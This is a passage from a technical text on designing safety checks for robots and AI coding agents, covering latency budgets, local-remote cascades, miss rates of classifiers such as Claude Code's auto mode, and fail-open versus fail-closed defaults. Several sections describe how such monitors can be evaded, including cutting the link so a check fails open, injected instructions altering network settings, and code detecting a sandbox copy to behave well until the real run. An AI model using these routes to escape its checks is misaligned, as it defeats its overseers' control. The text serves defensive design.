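No percentile covers every delay, because a reply may never come. Industrial engineers therefore assume that the network can fail in any way at any time, and they call a network treated this way a *black channel*. Following the end-to-end argument, the safety equipment at each end does all the checking of safety messages itself.

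PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how a widely used protocol does this. PROFIsafe carries messages between a safety controller and devices such as drives and laser scanners, over the same cables as ordinary factory traffic. The network may lose, repeat, delay, reorder or corrupt a message, or deliver it to the wrong device. PROFIsafe has four defences:

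- *Sequence numbers.* Sender and receiver each generate the same series of numbers. The number itself doesn't travel, but it goes into the checksum, so an old or misplaced message fails the test.
- *A codename* for each pair of sender and receiver, which exposes a misdirected message.
- *A 32-bit checksum*, which exposes corrupted data.
- *A watchdog*, a timer on the device that restarts whenever a valid new message arrives. If it runs out, the device goes to its safe state, for example by stopping a motor.

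PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the probability of a dangerous transmission failure below one in a billion per hour, whatever network carries the messages. That is less than 1% of the failure rate permitted at the highest safety level the protocol is suitable for.

OPC UA Safety, a related protocol, uses a watchdog timer that covers the whole round trip. The receiving program restarts the timer just before it sends each request, as the OPC Foundation's *7.2.2 Behaviour* specifies. The program checks the timer once per cycle, so it can react up to one cycle after the time has run out.

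The watchdog lets the latency budget use a fixed network delay instead of an unlimited one. The response time T in the separation formula then includes the full timeout, even though most replies arrive much sooner. A short timeout keeps the separation distance small but causes needless stops. If a robot exchanges ten messages a second with its verifier, allows 175 milliseconds for each reply, and 1% of replies are slower, as in Sivas, it will stop about once every ten seconds. Reducing false stops to one an hour requires a timeout that only one reply in 36,000 exceeds.

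This is why PROFIBUS & PROFINET International accepts wireless links only where they are available enough to avoid nuisance stops. *Black channel principle*, a page by the industrial electronics maker Phoenix Contact, describes safety signals that travel over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cloud services, and notes that wireless transmission may take longer. A remote verifier in a data centre can work the same way if the machine has enough space to allow a long timeout.

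These defences protect only the transmission of the verdict, so they won't catch a verifier's mistake, such as approving the wrong crossing. The checksum is meant to detect accidental corruption, so a verdict sent over a public network also needs a digital signature to guard against forgery.

### Delay in a coding agent

The coding agent rarely has to respond within milliseconds, but it makes many requests in a row. If a task involves 40 tool calls and each waits 300 milliseconds for a remote check, the developer waits an extra 12 seconds. That delay is noticeable but tolerable for a task that takes several minutes.

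Even a low rate of missed deadlines can interrupt many tasks. If a task requires 40 checks and each has an independent 1% chance of missing its deadline, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, so about 33% of tasks would be interrupted. To interrupt only one task in a hundred, the policy server could miss the deadline on no more than about one call in 4,000.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, given how delays clustered in Minneapolis. A laptop on a train or an overloaded server would produce similar clusters. The average stays at 0.4 misses per task, but fewer tasks have misses, and those that do have several in a row. At the extreme, 1% of tasks would miss all 40 checks. When misses cluster, retrying immediately is unlikely to help, and what the agent should do instead depends on whether the check fails open or closed.

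Sending fewer calls to the server reduces both problems more reliably. If 32 of the 40 calls only read files inside the project, a fixed rule on the laptop can clear them. Checking the remaining eight adds 2.4 seconds, and the chance of a miss falls to about 8%.

### Blocking, parallel and later checks

So far, each action has waited for its verdict. This *blocking* check can prevent any harm that the verification logic recognises, provided the enforcement point holds the action until the reply arrives. But it adds the full delay to every action, including harmless ones.

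A *parallel* check runs during the action, so the user waits for whichever takes longer. If each of the 40 calls takes 500 milliseconds by itself, the task takes 32 seconds with blocking checks and 20 with parallel ones. If each call takes only 100 milliseconds, the task takes 16 seconds with blocking checks and 12 with parallel ones, but every action finishes before its parallel check does. Parallel checks therefore save the least time on quick actions and are also least able to stop them.

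The designer can remove much of the waiting by finding the step in an action that can't be undone and blocking only there, so that earlier steps run during the check. The laptop can download a package while the policy server looks up its name, and install it only after approval. It can also run a command on a copy of the project and replace the original once the server approves.

*Later review* examines the record after the action is finished. It can't prevent the first harm unless that harm develops slowly, but it can help repair reversible damage and keep the harm from happening again. It depends on a complete record. NSPE argues that a system should be able to prove what it decided and which data and model it used, whether or not it was connected at the time.

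| Harm | Blocking check | Parallel check | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot enters the road in front of a car | Prevents it if the robot waits at the kerb | Prevents it only if there is still room to brake | Too late; can change the route for the next robot |
| Agent sends a password to a stranger | Prevents it | Usually too late | Too late; someone can change the password |
| Agent installs a malicious package | Prevents it | Prevents it if installation waits for the verdict | Can remove the package, which may already have run |
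| Agent spoils a file under version control | Prevents it | Prevents it or restores the file | Restores the file |
| Pump setting wears out a bearing over several weeks | Impossible from shore while the ship is at sea | Impossible from shore while the ship is at sea | Prevents it if the office reads the log in time |

A deadline can be weeks long, as in the ship's last row. If a setting slowly damages a bearing, the office ashore can catch it in time by reading the logs when the ship reaches its next port.

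### When the local check is the slow one

A check that runs locally avoids network delay but can still be slow. If a small language model on the laptop took 1.5 seconds per call, 40 calls would take a minute, five times as long as the remote check in the example above. The local verifier also shares the laptop's processor and memory with the agent, so it may be slowest when the agent is busiest.

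The work a device does to help a remote check also takes time. Fezeu and colleagues tried a program that compresses data from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) to a third of its size. Compressing the data took about 47 milliseconds and decompressing it took another 15, which together used more than half of a 100-millisecond allowance, not counting the time to send the data over the network.

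Cryptographic evidence can add further delay. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that senses people's movements from Wi-Fi signals and attaches to each decision a proof that the approved model produced it. To save effort, the system groups neighbouring decisions into batches, and low-power devices can pass the proving to a gateway. An action that had to wait for its proof would also wait for the rest of its batch, and perhaps for the network link to the gateway. These proofs suit later review better than checks with a short deadline.

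### Measuring the budget under load

A test on an idle laptop or a parked robot measures the best case. The designer should test the check while the device does its normal work, with the cameras streaming or the compiler running. The verifier should be handling its peak load at the time, since queues grow quickly once many systems share it. A robot should drive its real routes during the test, including the places where it changes base station.

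The most useful place to measure is the enforcement point, which can time each request from sending to release with a single clock, so two machines don't have to be synchronised. But this misses the delay in the sensors before the request and in the motors after the verdict. Provost and colleagues captured those delays using physical events, with motion sensors on both steering wheels, a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen. Because the measurements were made in two places, they set both clocks by GPS, which kept them within about 13 microseconds of each other. Their earlier method, which took the time from a network server, could be off by 4 milliseconds.

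A load test should send its requests on a fixed schedule. A test program that waits for each reply before sending the next request will record a four-second stall as one slow reply. If the robot sends ten requests a second, the same stall delays about 40 of them.

*Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026) reports the median, the 95th percentile and the share of replies that took longer than a fixed threshold, because an average can hide occasional stalls. For a safety check, the natural threshold is the deadline, and a request that gets no reply counts as missing it.

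Ruling out rare misses takes many measurements. If none of *n* independent requests misses the deadline, the designer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence that fewer than one call in 4,000 misses the deadline takes around 12,000 requests with no misses. Because misses cluster, the designer has to spread those requests over different days, hours and places. Requests sent on one quiet afternoon would mostly show the miss rate for that afternoon.

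## Combining a small local check with a larger remote one

When the laptop clears routine tool calls itself and sends only the rest to the policy server, the two checks form a *cascade*. A small local check looks at every action and decides the clear cases. It *escalates* the others, meaning it holds them and sends them to the remote verifier for a decision. The delivery robot can work the same way, crossing quiet side streets on its own and contacting the operator only at busy junctions.

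Every action waits for the local check, and the escalated ones also wait for the network and the remote verdict. This gives

mean delay = local time + escalation rate × (round trip + remote time)

Suppose the local check takes 20 milliseconds, the round trip and the remote verdict together take 600 milliseconds, and the laptop escalates 5% of actions. The mean delay is 20 + 0.05 × 600 = 50 milliseconds, against 600 if every action went straight to the server. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cascade for cybersecurity decisions, gives the break-even escalation rate as 1 minus the ratio of the fast check's time to the slow one's. The cascade saves time below that rate, which is about 97% in this example, so speed is rarely a reason to reject a cascade with a quick first stage.

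In this example, 95% of actions wait 20 milliseconds and the 5% that are escalated wait 620, so no action waits the mean of 50. Over a task of 40 tool calls, the average total wait falls from 24 seconds to 2, but the chance that at least one call waits 620 milliseconds is still 87%. If an escalated action has a deadline, the latency budget has to allow 620 milliseconds for the check.

Real cascades have the same long tail. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) timed cascades that score students' work. A cascade of a small and a large GPT model had a median time of 1.2 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for the large model alone. Its 95th percentile was only slightly lower, at 10.5 seconds compared with 11.2.

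### Missed harm and false alarms

A check can fail by letting a harmful action through (a *miss*) or by blocking a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Suppose the local check clears 10% of harmful actions, and the remote verifier approves 2% of the harmful actions that reach it. Of 1,000 harmful actions, the local check clears 100 and escalates 900, and the remote verifier then approves 18 of those. In total 118 go through, or 11.8%. In general,

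combined miss rate = local miss rate + (1 − local miss rate) × remote miss rate

The remote verifier cannot catch anything the local check does not escalate, so even a perfect one would leave the total miss rate at 10%. Halving the local miss rate lowers the total to 6.9%, compared with 10.9% for halving the remote one.

The 2% miss rate has to be measured on escalated actions, which are usually harder to judge than average. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that moving the escalation threshold changes both how many cases reach the next stage and how difficult they are. A miss rate measured on a general benchmark may therefore be too low.

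A stricter rule is to send every action to both checkers and allow it only if both approve. Giving each checker a veto has the same effect as long as both respond. If one doesn't respond, the approval rule blocks the action, but the veto rule allows it unless the other checker vetoes it.

The table compares the rules using the figures above and three further assumptions: the local check flags 5% of harmless actions, the remote verifier blocks 2% of the harmless actions it sees, and the two make mistakes independently.

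| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check alone | 10% | 5% | 20 ms |
| Remote verifier alone | 2% | 2% | 600 ms |
| Cascade | 11.8% | 0.1% | 50 ms |
| Both must approve (either may veto) | 0.2% | 6.9% | About 600 ms |

The cascade blocks an action only if both checkers object, so it has very few false alarms and the most misses. Requiring both checkers to approve an action results in very few misses but the most false alarms. In tasks with 40 harmless tool calls, the cascade would wrongly block at least one call about 4% of the time, while double approval would do so about 94% of the time, which few developers would tolerate for long.

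A designer can use both rules on the same machine. The cascade suits frequent actions whose harm someone can undo, while double approval suits rare, serious ones, such as sending customer records out of the company. On the delivery robot, the decision to start crossing can go through a cascade, but the obstacle sensor should still be able to block the crossing after the operator has approved it.

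### Error rates from a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of a working cascade. Fixed rules first approve actions such as reading files and editing inside the project folder. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model, which answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

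| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed (of 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the quick stage had caught. The miss formula implies that it approved roughly 11% of the flagged real actions and 4% of the flagged thefts. The quick stage leans towards blocking because a false alarm only leads to a second check, while an action it misses is not checked again. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

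In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwriting the project's history.

A loose local rule can undo all of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, half of the active command-line users had written rules to allow shell commands. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run. Commands that match such a rule would never reach the classifier, so auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on.

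### When both checkers make the same mistakes

The 0.2% in the table above holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. If the local check also missed every action that the remote verifier misses, the two together would miss 2%, no better than the remote verifier alone.

An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows how much two checkers' misses overlapped. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers refused only 6. If the two checkers' errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding a human veto to auto mode would therefore have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own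 code, so developers with more at stake might do better.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, shows how a second stage can reduce false alarms and how errors shared by both stages remove that benefit. In its example, 5% of the suspected flaws are real. A first scorer flags 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the others, so only 14% of its flags are correct. A second judge, which keeps 85% of the real flaws it receives and 10% of the others, raises that to 57%. Per thousand suspected flaws, a person then has to review 67 instead of 330, but those include 38 real flaws instead of 45.

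If the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes, the improvement disappears. The review concludes that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". Anthropic's figures suggest this is too strong, since both of its stages use the same model and false alarms still fell by a factor of about twenty. Letting the model reason was evidently enough to correct many hasty refusals. But the second stage never checked the actions that the first cleared, so the figures don't show whether it would have caught any that should have been blocked.

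### How much a larger model helps

The usual argument for a remote verifier is that it can run a larger model. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels chatbot conversations as safe or harmful. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases flagged. A perfect model scores 1. On the same test set, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.670 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.705.

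An ideal cascade of the two models would have scored 0.810 while sending only 5% of cases to the large one. It beats the large model alone because the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. No real system can reach this score, since that would require knowing the correct answers in advance, but it shows that a cascade's value depends heavily on choosing the right cases to escalate.

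The gap between small and large models can be much wider when the question is whether someone has permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses pairs of related cases to test whether guard models take authorisation into account. A model with 9 billion parameters got both cases right in 4 of 24 pairs, while a model from the same family with 27 billion did so in 23. A small guard on the laptop may therefore be able to spot an obviously abusive request but not to tell whether a particular developer is allowed to delete a particular database. The laptop should escalate every question about permission, however confident the small model is.

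A larger verifier doesn't help if it lacks the relevant facts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several approval systems on the same two benchmarks of coding tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly causes harm. The second has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a script or program that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of these 102 tasks has a safe version with the same command but harmless code, so blocking the safe version is always a false alarm.

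| System | Harm on SABER | Harm when the code hides it | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules that escalate unclear cases to a model | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Guard model, 20 billion parameters | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

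The larger guard did no better than the smaller one on SABER, although they are different products and the gap is small enough to be chance. The cascade of rules and a model barely reduced the hidden harm. A command such as `make clean` looks harmless, but what it deletes depends on a file that none of the text-based checkers were given.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what the command changes, reads and tries to contact. It sends a summary to a separate model, which approves the result or has it rolled back. Without the summary, the same model blocked 62% of the safe counterparts to the dangerous tasks, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous ones.

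This is a sensible way to divide a check between a laptop and a server. The laptop has the files and can observe the effects, while the server has the better model. The median summary is 0.9 kilobytes, against 62.5 for the full record. A typical approval takes 3.2 seconds and the copy adds half a second, so if fixed rules clear 32 of 40 calls, the other eight add about half a minute to the task. A program could detect the copy and behave well until the real run, and Wu and colleagues didn't test against attackers who try this.

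### Checking answers without a connection

The ship's maintenance assistant has no remote stage at sea, so its local checks can escalate only to an engineer on board. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested such checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer, with no network access. They loaded 950 passages from Wikipedia articles and asked 300 questions. The passages answered 100 of the questions. Another 100 were about topics the passages didn't cover, and the last 100 were about covered topics, but the relevant passage didn't contain the answer. For each question, the computer retrieved the most similar passages, and a language model had to answer from them or decline. The study compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

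One check, a *retrieval-score gate*, declines a question if no retrieved passage is similar enough to it. The study measures the gate by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the gate should accept scores higher than a randomly chosen one it should decline. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

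The AUROC was 0.97 for questions on uncovered topics and 0.68 for unanswerable questions on covered topics. With the threshold set to keep about 90% of the answerable questions, the gate rejected 88% of the first kind and 28% of the second. On the ship, the gate would usually reject a question about a pump that is in none of the manuals, but it would often let through a question about a fault that the right pump's manual doesn't mention. The second case is probably more dangerous because the answer would cite a genuine page.

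An *output validator* rejects malformed answers, in this case those with a citation but no text. The smallest model gave 27 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 90 empty ones. The validator turned the 90 empty answers into refusals, which cut the risk, meaning the share of answered questions without a correct answer, from 0.81 to 0.46. All 23 wrong answers remained, so the check doesn't make the model more truthful, but it is still worth having because it takes almost no time and rejected no correct answers.

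The slowest check was an *entailment verifier*, a second model that judges whether a passage supports the answer. With three passages, it took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds per answer, and its AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was between 0.50 and 0.64. Adding it to the other checks caught at most 5 more of the hundred unanswerable questions on covered topics and lost 3 to 7 correct answers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a small verifier and a crude method of turning answers into statements, so a better implementation might do more.

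Checking whether the answer's words appear in a passage didn't help either. When the largest model answered questions it should have declined, 22 of its 23 answers matched text in the passages. None of these checks can establish that a manual is correct, and in the same study most answers planted through a poisoned document update passed them.

### Safe Browsing and what to escalate by default

Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, has combined a local list with a remote lookup for years. Google's *Local List Mode* describes the older method. The browser computes a hash of the web address and compares the first four bytes with a list stored on the device. If nothing matches, the browser treats the site as safe without contacting Google. If there is a match, it sends those four bytes to Google, receives the full hashes that begin with them, and warns the user only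 if one is identical to its own. The remote lookup removes the false alarms that occur when the hashes of different addresses happen to start with the same four bytes.

The remote check can't reduce misses, because an address that isn't on the local list never reaches the server. By 2024 this had become a serious problem because browsers updated the list every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024). If a site is up for ten minutes and browsers update the list every 30, at most a third of them update it while the site exists, even if Google lists the site immediately.

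Google therefore stopped treating unknown sites as safe by default. In *Real Time Mode*, the device also stores a list of sites that are probably harmless. The browser checks these against the local threat list as before, and asks the server about every other site unless it has a recent answer stored. If the server lookup fails, the browser uses the local threat list.

More lookups send more private data off the device. To limit this, the browser encrypts the partial hashes and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay receives the user's network address but can't read the hashes, and Google reads the hashes without receiving the address. The server still recognises only sites Google has already confirmed as unsafe.

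The coding agent can copy this design for software packages. The local check can keep a list of the exact versions the company has approved, let those through at once, and escalate everything else. A local list of malicious packages would miss one that appeared this morning.

### Setting the escalation threshold

Many local checks give each action a risk score and escalate anything above a threshold. A designer should derive the threshold from the miss rate that the whole system can tolerate, by turning the miss formula round:

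highest local miss rate = (total limit − remote miss rate) ÷ (1 − remote miss rate)

If the limit is 3% and the remote verifier misses 2%, the local check is allowed to miss about 1%. If the limit is below 2%, no threshold will meet it, and the designer needs a better remote verifier or a rule that both checks must approve.

The next step is to collect harmful actions like those the system might attempt and find a threshold that at most 1% of them fall below. The threshold then has to be confirmed on a separate set of actions. By the 3/*n* rule used for missed deadlines, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 harmful examples with no misses. Running ordinary work through the check gives the escalation rate, which goes into the delay formula. If the delay is too long, the local check needs improvement or better evidence, because raising the threshold would exceed the 1% miss limit.

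Thresholds rarely perform exactly as planned on new cases. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a cascade that stops AI agents' attempts that are likely to fail, with thresholds chosen to meet a target detection rate. On new cases, the average rate came within 2.4 percentage points of the target. That gap is small for a 90% target but large if the system may miss only 1%. Small samples make this worse. On the Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the gate's threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, aiming to keep 90% of the answerable questions. They met that target in only 61% of 2,000 random splits.

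If the local check may also block actions outright, it escalates to the remote check those actions whose scores fall within a band around its decision point. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows that the same band width doesn't suit every kind of content. For toxic language, the decision point was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 on each side escalated everything from 0 to 0.30, which was most of the traffic. A margin of 0.05 escalated only the borderline cases.

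All of this assumes that the small model's confidence scores are reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that if a small model is confident when it is wrong, the cascade keeps hard cases and loses accuracy without any visible sign. Even accurate uncertainty scores are an imperfect guide, because they don't show whether the larger model would do better. Lee and colleagues trained a separate program to predict that, and it identified the cases worth sending with an average F1 of 0.50, against 0.35 for a rule based on the small model's uncertainty.

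The threshold needs recalibrating whenever the agent, the kind of work or either of the two checking models changes. Between changes, the laptop can send the remote verifier a random sample of the actions it has cleared, because otherwise nobody learns what the local check missed. In trials of its two-stage monitor for AI agents, the data company Snowflake had three models review every record, including those the monitor had cleared, and had people examine the disagreements.

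Random audits are slow to find rare harmful actions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful and the local check misses one. Auditing 1% of cleared actions would find a miss about once every 100 days. Planting known dangerous actions in a test environment reveals what the check misses much sooner, provided that the people tuning the check don't see all of them. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

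Recalibration has to wait until the ship is in port. The engineering office can then review the log, mark the questions the assistant should have declined, and load a new threshold along with the next set of manuals.

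## Deciding what happens when the remote verifier does not answer

When a laptop escalates a tool call, it holds the action until the policy server replies. If no reply comes, the enforcement point must still decide what to do with an action that the local check could not clear. The right choice depends on the action and partly on why the verdict is missing.

### Late answers, errors and lost links

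When the timer runs out, the device cannot tell whether the reply is slow or the connection is broken. If an approval arrives after that, it is too old to use. A robot waiting to cross a street, for example, should discard a late approval and ask again, because the operator who gave it saw the street as it was several seconds earlier. A late refusal is still useful, since a laptop that has already installed a package can remove it and warn the developer.

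An error is a reply that contains no verdict. Microsoft's guide for companies that build remote verifiers gives examples of two kinds of error, a service that is temporarily unavailable and a request that lacks a required field. Retrying may work after a temporary outage, but a malformed request will fail every time. Malformed requests are also more dangerous because the local system supplies much of the request, so if errors count as approvals, an agent could get its own action approved by sending a malformed request.

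A link can fail by accident, for example when the robot drives into an underpass or the server is overloaded. An attacker can also cut it by jamming the robot's radio, blocking the policy server's address on a café's Wi-Fi, or using injected instructions to make the coding agent change the laptop's network settings. The device can't reliably tell an attack from an accident, so the designer of any check that guards against an adversary has to assume that an attacker may have chosen when the link went down.

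### Five possible responses

The enforcement point can let the action proceed, stop it, fall back to a local check, move the whole system to a safe state, or rely on a lease. The table gives a plausible choice for each of seven actions.

| Action without a verdict | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a file under version control | Proceed, and mark the edit for later review | Someone can restore the file |
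| Agent sends customer records to an outside service | Stop | Nobody can recall the records |
| Agent installs a package | Fall back to a local check that allows only approved versions | The list of approved versions is on the laptop |
| Robot wants to start crossing a busy junction | Stop | It can wait safely on the pavement |
| Robot is halfway across | Move to a safe state: finish crossing, then halt | Halting in the road is dangerous |
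| Robot reaches a quiet side street | Use a lease | The operator cleared the street in advance |
| Assistant proposes a pump setting at sea | Use a lease | The office approved a range before departure |

Stopping withholds one action, while moving to a safe state changes what the whole system is doing. In a cascade, rerunning the local check as a fallback adds nothing, because that check escalated the action when it could not decide. The fallback has to be a stricter rule, which will block some harmless actions that the remote verifier would have approved.

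### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building AI agents that work with a company's email, records and other tools. *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (Visual Studio Magazine, September 2025) describes a new feature that lets an outside security service approve or block an agent's action before the agent takes it. These agents run in the cloud rather than locally, but the same timeout rule could apply to an agent on a laptop.

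Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the service the user's request, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, and the tool and inputs the agent has chosen. The service has one second to reply. In an example from Microsoft's developer guide, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the agent puts a stranger's address in the blind-copy field. The service replies that the agent must not send the email. If that reply took 1.1 seconds, the default rule would let the agent send the email anyway, and the stranger would receive it.

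When Microsoft announced the feature, a missing reply counted as approval. By February 2026, Microsoft's setup instructions described a setting for when the service is late or returns an error. The default is to let the agent respond, but administrators can choose to block it. However, a note on the same page states that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, without mentioning the option to block. As of June 2026, the developer guide also lists "allow" as the result of a late reply and doesn't mention the setting.

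The security company CrowdStrike sells a service that plugs into this feature. According to its documentation, Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, as of July 2026, Copilot Studio waits one second for an answer and then applies whichever behaviour the administrator chose. Microsoft's notes are less definite, probably because they describe only the default. An administrator who has chosen to block should still test that setting, because the wording is unclear.

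The default keeps a customer's agents working when another company's service fails, and Copilot Studio's built-in defences against injected instructions still apply. But Microsoft (2026) describes an agent's capabilities as effectively equivalent to running code in the customer's environment. By that description, an agent that can send email or change records is a good candidate for blocking when the verifier does not answer. Administrators choose the behaviour for a whole environment (a container for a group of agents), so an agent's harmless lookups and outgoing emails are treated the same unless the company splits them between agents in different environments.

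The limit also restricts which verifiers a company can use. Caper, the system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, typically needs 3.2 seconds to approve an action. With a one-second limit and the default setting, most actions would run before Caper had finished checking them. The connection test that Microsoft prescribes runs during setup, so a service can pass it and later become too slow without anyone noticing.

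### The cost of each default

Let *m* be the verifier's miss rate and *u* the share of calls that get no verdict. If the system fails open, all the harmful actions in the share *u* go through. The verifier rules on the remaining share, 1 − *u*, and misses *m* of the harmful actions there. The combined miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m* = *m* + *u*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 2% and *u* = 0.1%, the miss rate is about 2.1%, so failing open adds very little to it if harmful actions are no more likely than others to go unanswered. They could be more likely to time out if, for example, they involve long scripts, which may take longer to analyse than short commands. If 5% of harmful actions time out, the miss rate rises to 6.9%.

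If an attacker can cut the link at will, *u* is 1 for the actions that matter and the miss rate is 100%. The company's statistics would hardly change, because the attacker needs the link down for only one call. A low average rate of unanswered calls is therefore not evidence that failing open is safe.

Failing closed avoids these misses but blocks every unanswered action. At *u* = 0.1%, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 1,000 of them blocked. If failures are independent, a developer whose task sends 40 calls to the server has about a 4% chance of at least one block.

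Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. The verifier would probably have caught that action if it had answered, so failing closed causes roughly a thousand needless interruptions for each harmful action it stops. A more reliable link reduces both numbers but leaves the ratio the same. If each interruption takes a developer one minute, a thousand of them take about 17 hours. That time is worth losing to prevent the theft of a customer database, but not to prevent damage to a file that someone can restore.

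The ratio changes completely when an attacker causes the silence, because the unanswered actions then include the one the attacker wants to get through. But failing closed lets anyone who can take down the policy server stop every agent that depends on it.

Asking the developer to decide when the server does not answer is a weak compromise for serious actions, given that the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

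### How browsers gave up on asking

For years, web browsers used a check that failed open. A website proves its identity with a *certificate*, a signed statement that links its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser asked the issuer's server whether the certificate had been revoked, and accepted the certificate if no answer came.

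*No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the ImperialViolet blog by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why browsers didn't require an answer from the servers that report revoked certificates. Those servers sometimes failed. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocked them until the guest had logged in, on a page whose own certificate needed checking. And if every browser had refused to connect without an answer, an attacker could have taken down many websites by overwhelming one certificate issuer's server.

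Failing open made the check useless against most of the attackers it was meant to stop. To exploit a revoked certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation request to the issuer too. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Successful lookups were also slow, taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and they revealed to the issuer which websites a person visited.

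Chrome stopped doing most of these lookups and had Google send each browser a list of important revocations instead. An attacker can block the list too, but has to keep blocking it from the moment of revocation, whereas they need to block a lookup only during the attack. The list's main weakness was that it included few revocations. In 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* put it at about 35,000 out of four million, or about 1%.

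CRLite lets Mozilla's Firefox keep all certificate revocations on the device. The issuers' full lists total about 300 megabytes, and a browser would have to download them again regularly. CRLite compresses them so that the average user downloads 300 kilobytes a day, in updates every 12 hours. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds.

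The remote service is disappearing. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt had switched off its OCSP service, mainly to protect users' privacy. *Atlas* (2026) describes a system for connected devices such as sensors, in which gateways check compressed revocation data locally and refuse connections from compromised devices.

Local data also makes failing closed much more practical. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* sets the goal that, wherever possible, the browser treat a certificate as invalid if it can't determine the certificate's status. *F-PKI* (2021) points out that doing this with a remote lookup requires highly available and redundant servers, because otherwise one failure breaks legitimate connections. A lookup on the device works even on networks such as hotel Wi-Fi, where the remote server may be unreachable.

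Google's Safe Browsing moved from a local list towards a remote lookup because many unsafe websites appeared and disappeared between updates. A certificate, by contrast, can be valid for up to 398 days, so a revocation list that is 12 hours old still catches most misuse.

A remote check that fails open is still useful when the attacker can't interfere with the connection. Langley gives the example of a signed program sent by email. The sender can attach a program with a revoked signature, but would also have to intercept the recipient's lookup to hide the revocation. Similarly, a stranger who publishes a malicious software package usually can't cut the link between a developer's laptop and the policy server, so even a check that fails open would stop most installations. The protection ends if something already on the laptop, such as an agent following injected instructions, can cut the link.

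### When stopping is dangerous

A coding agent can usually stop without harm, although a half-finished change to a database may be worse than either the old version or the new one. Physical machines are harder to stop safely. A drone can't switch off its motors in the air, and a ship that shuts down its engine in a narrow channel may run aground.

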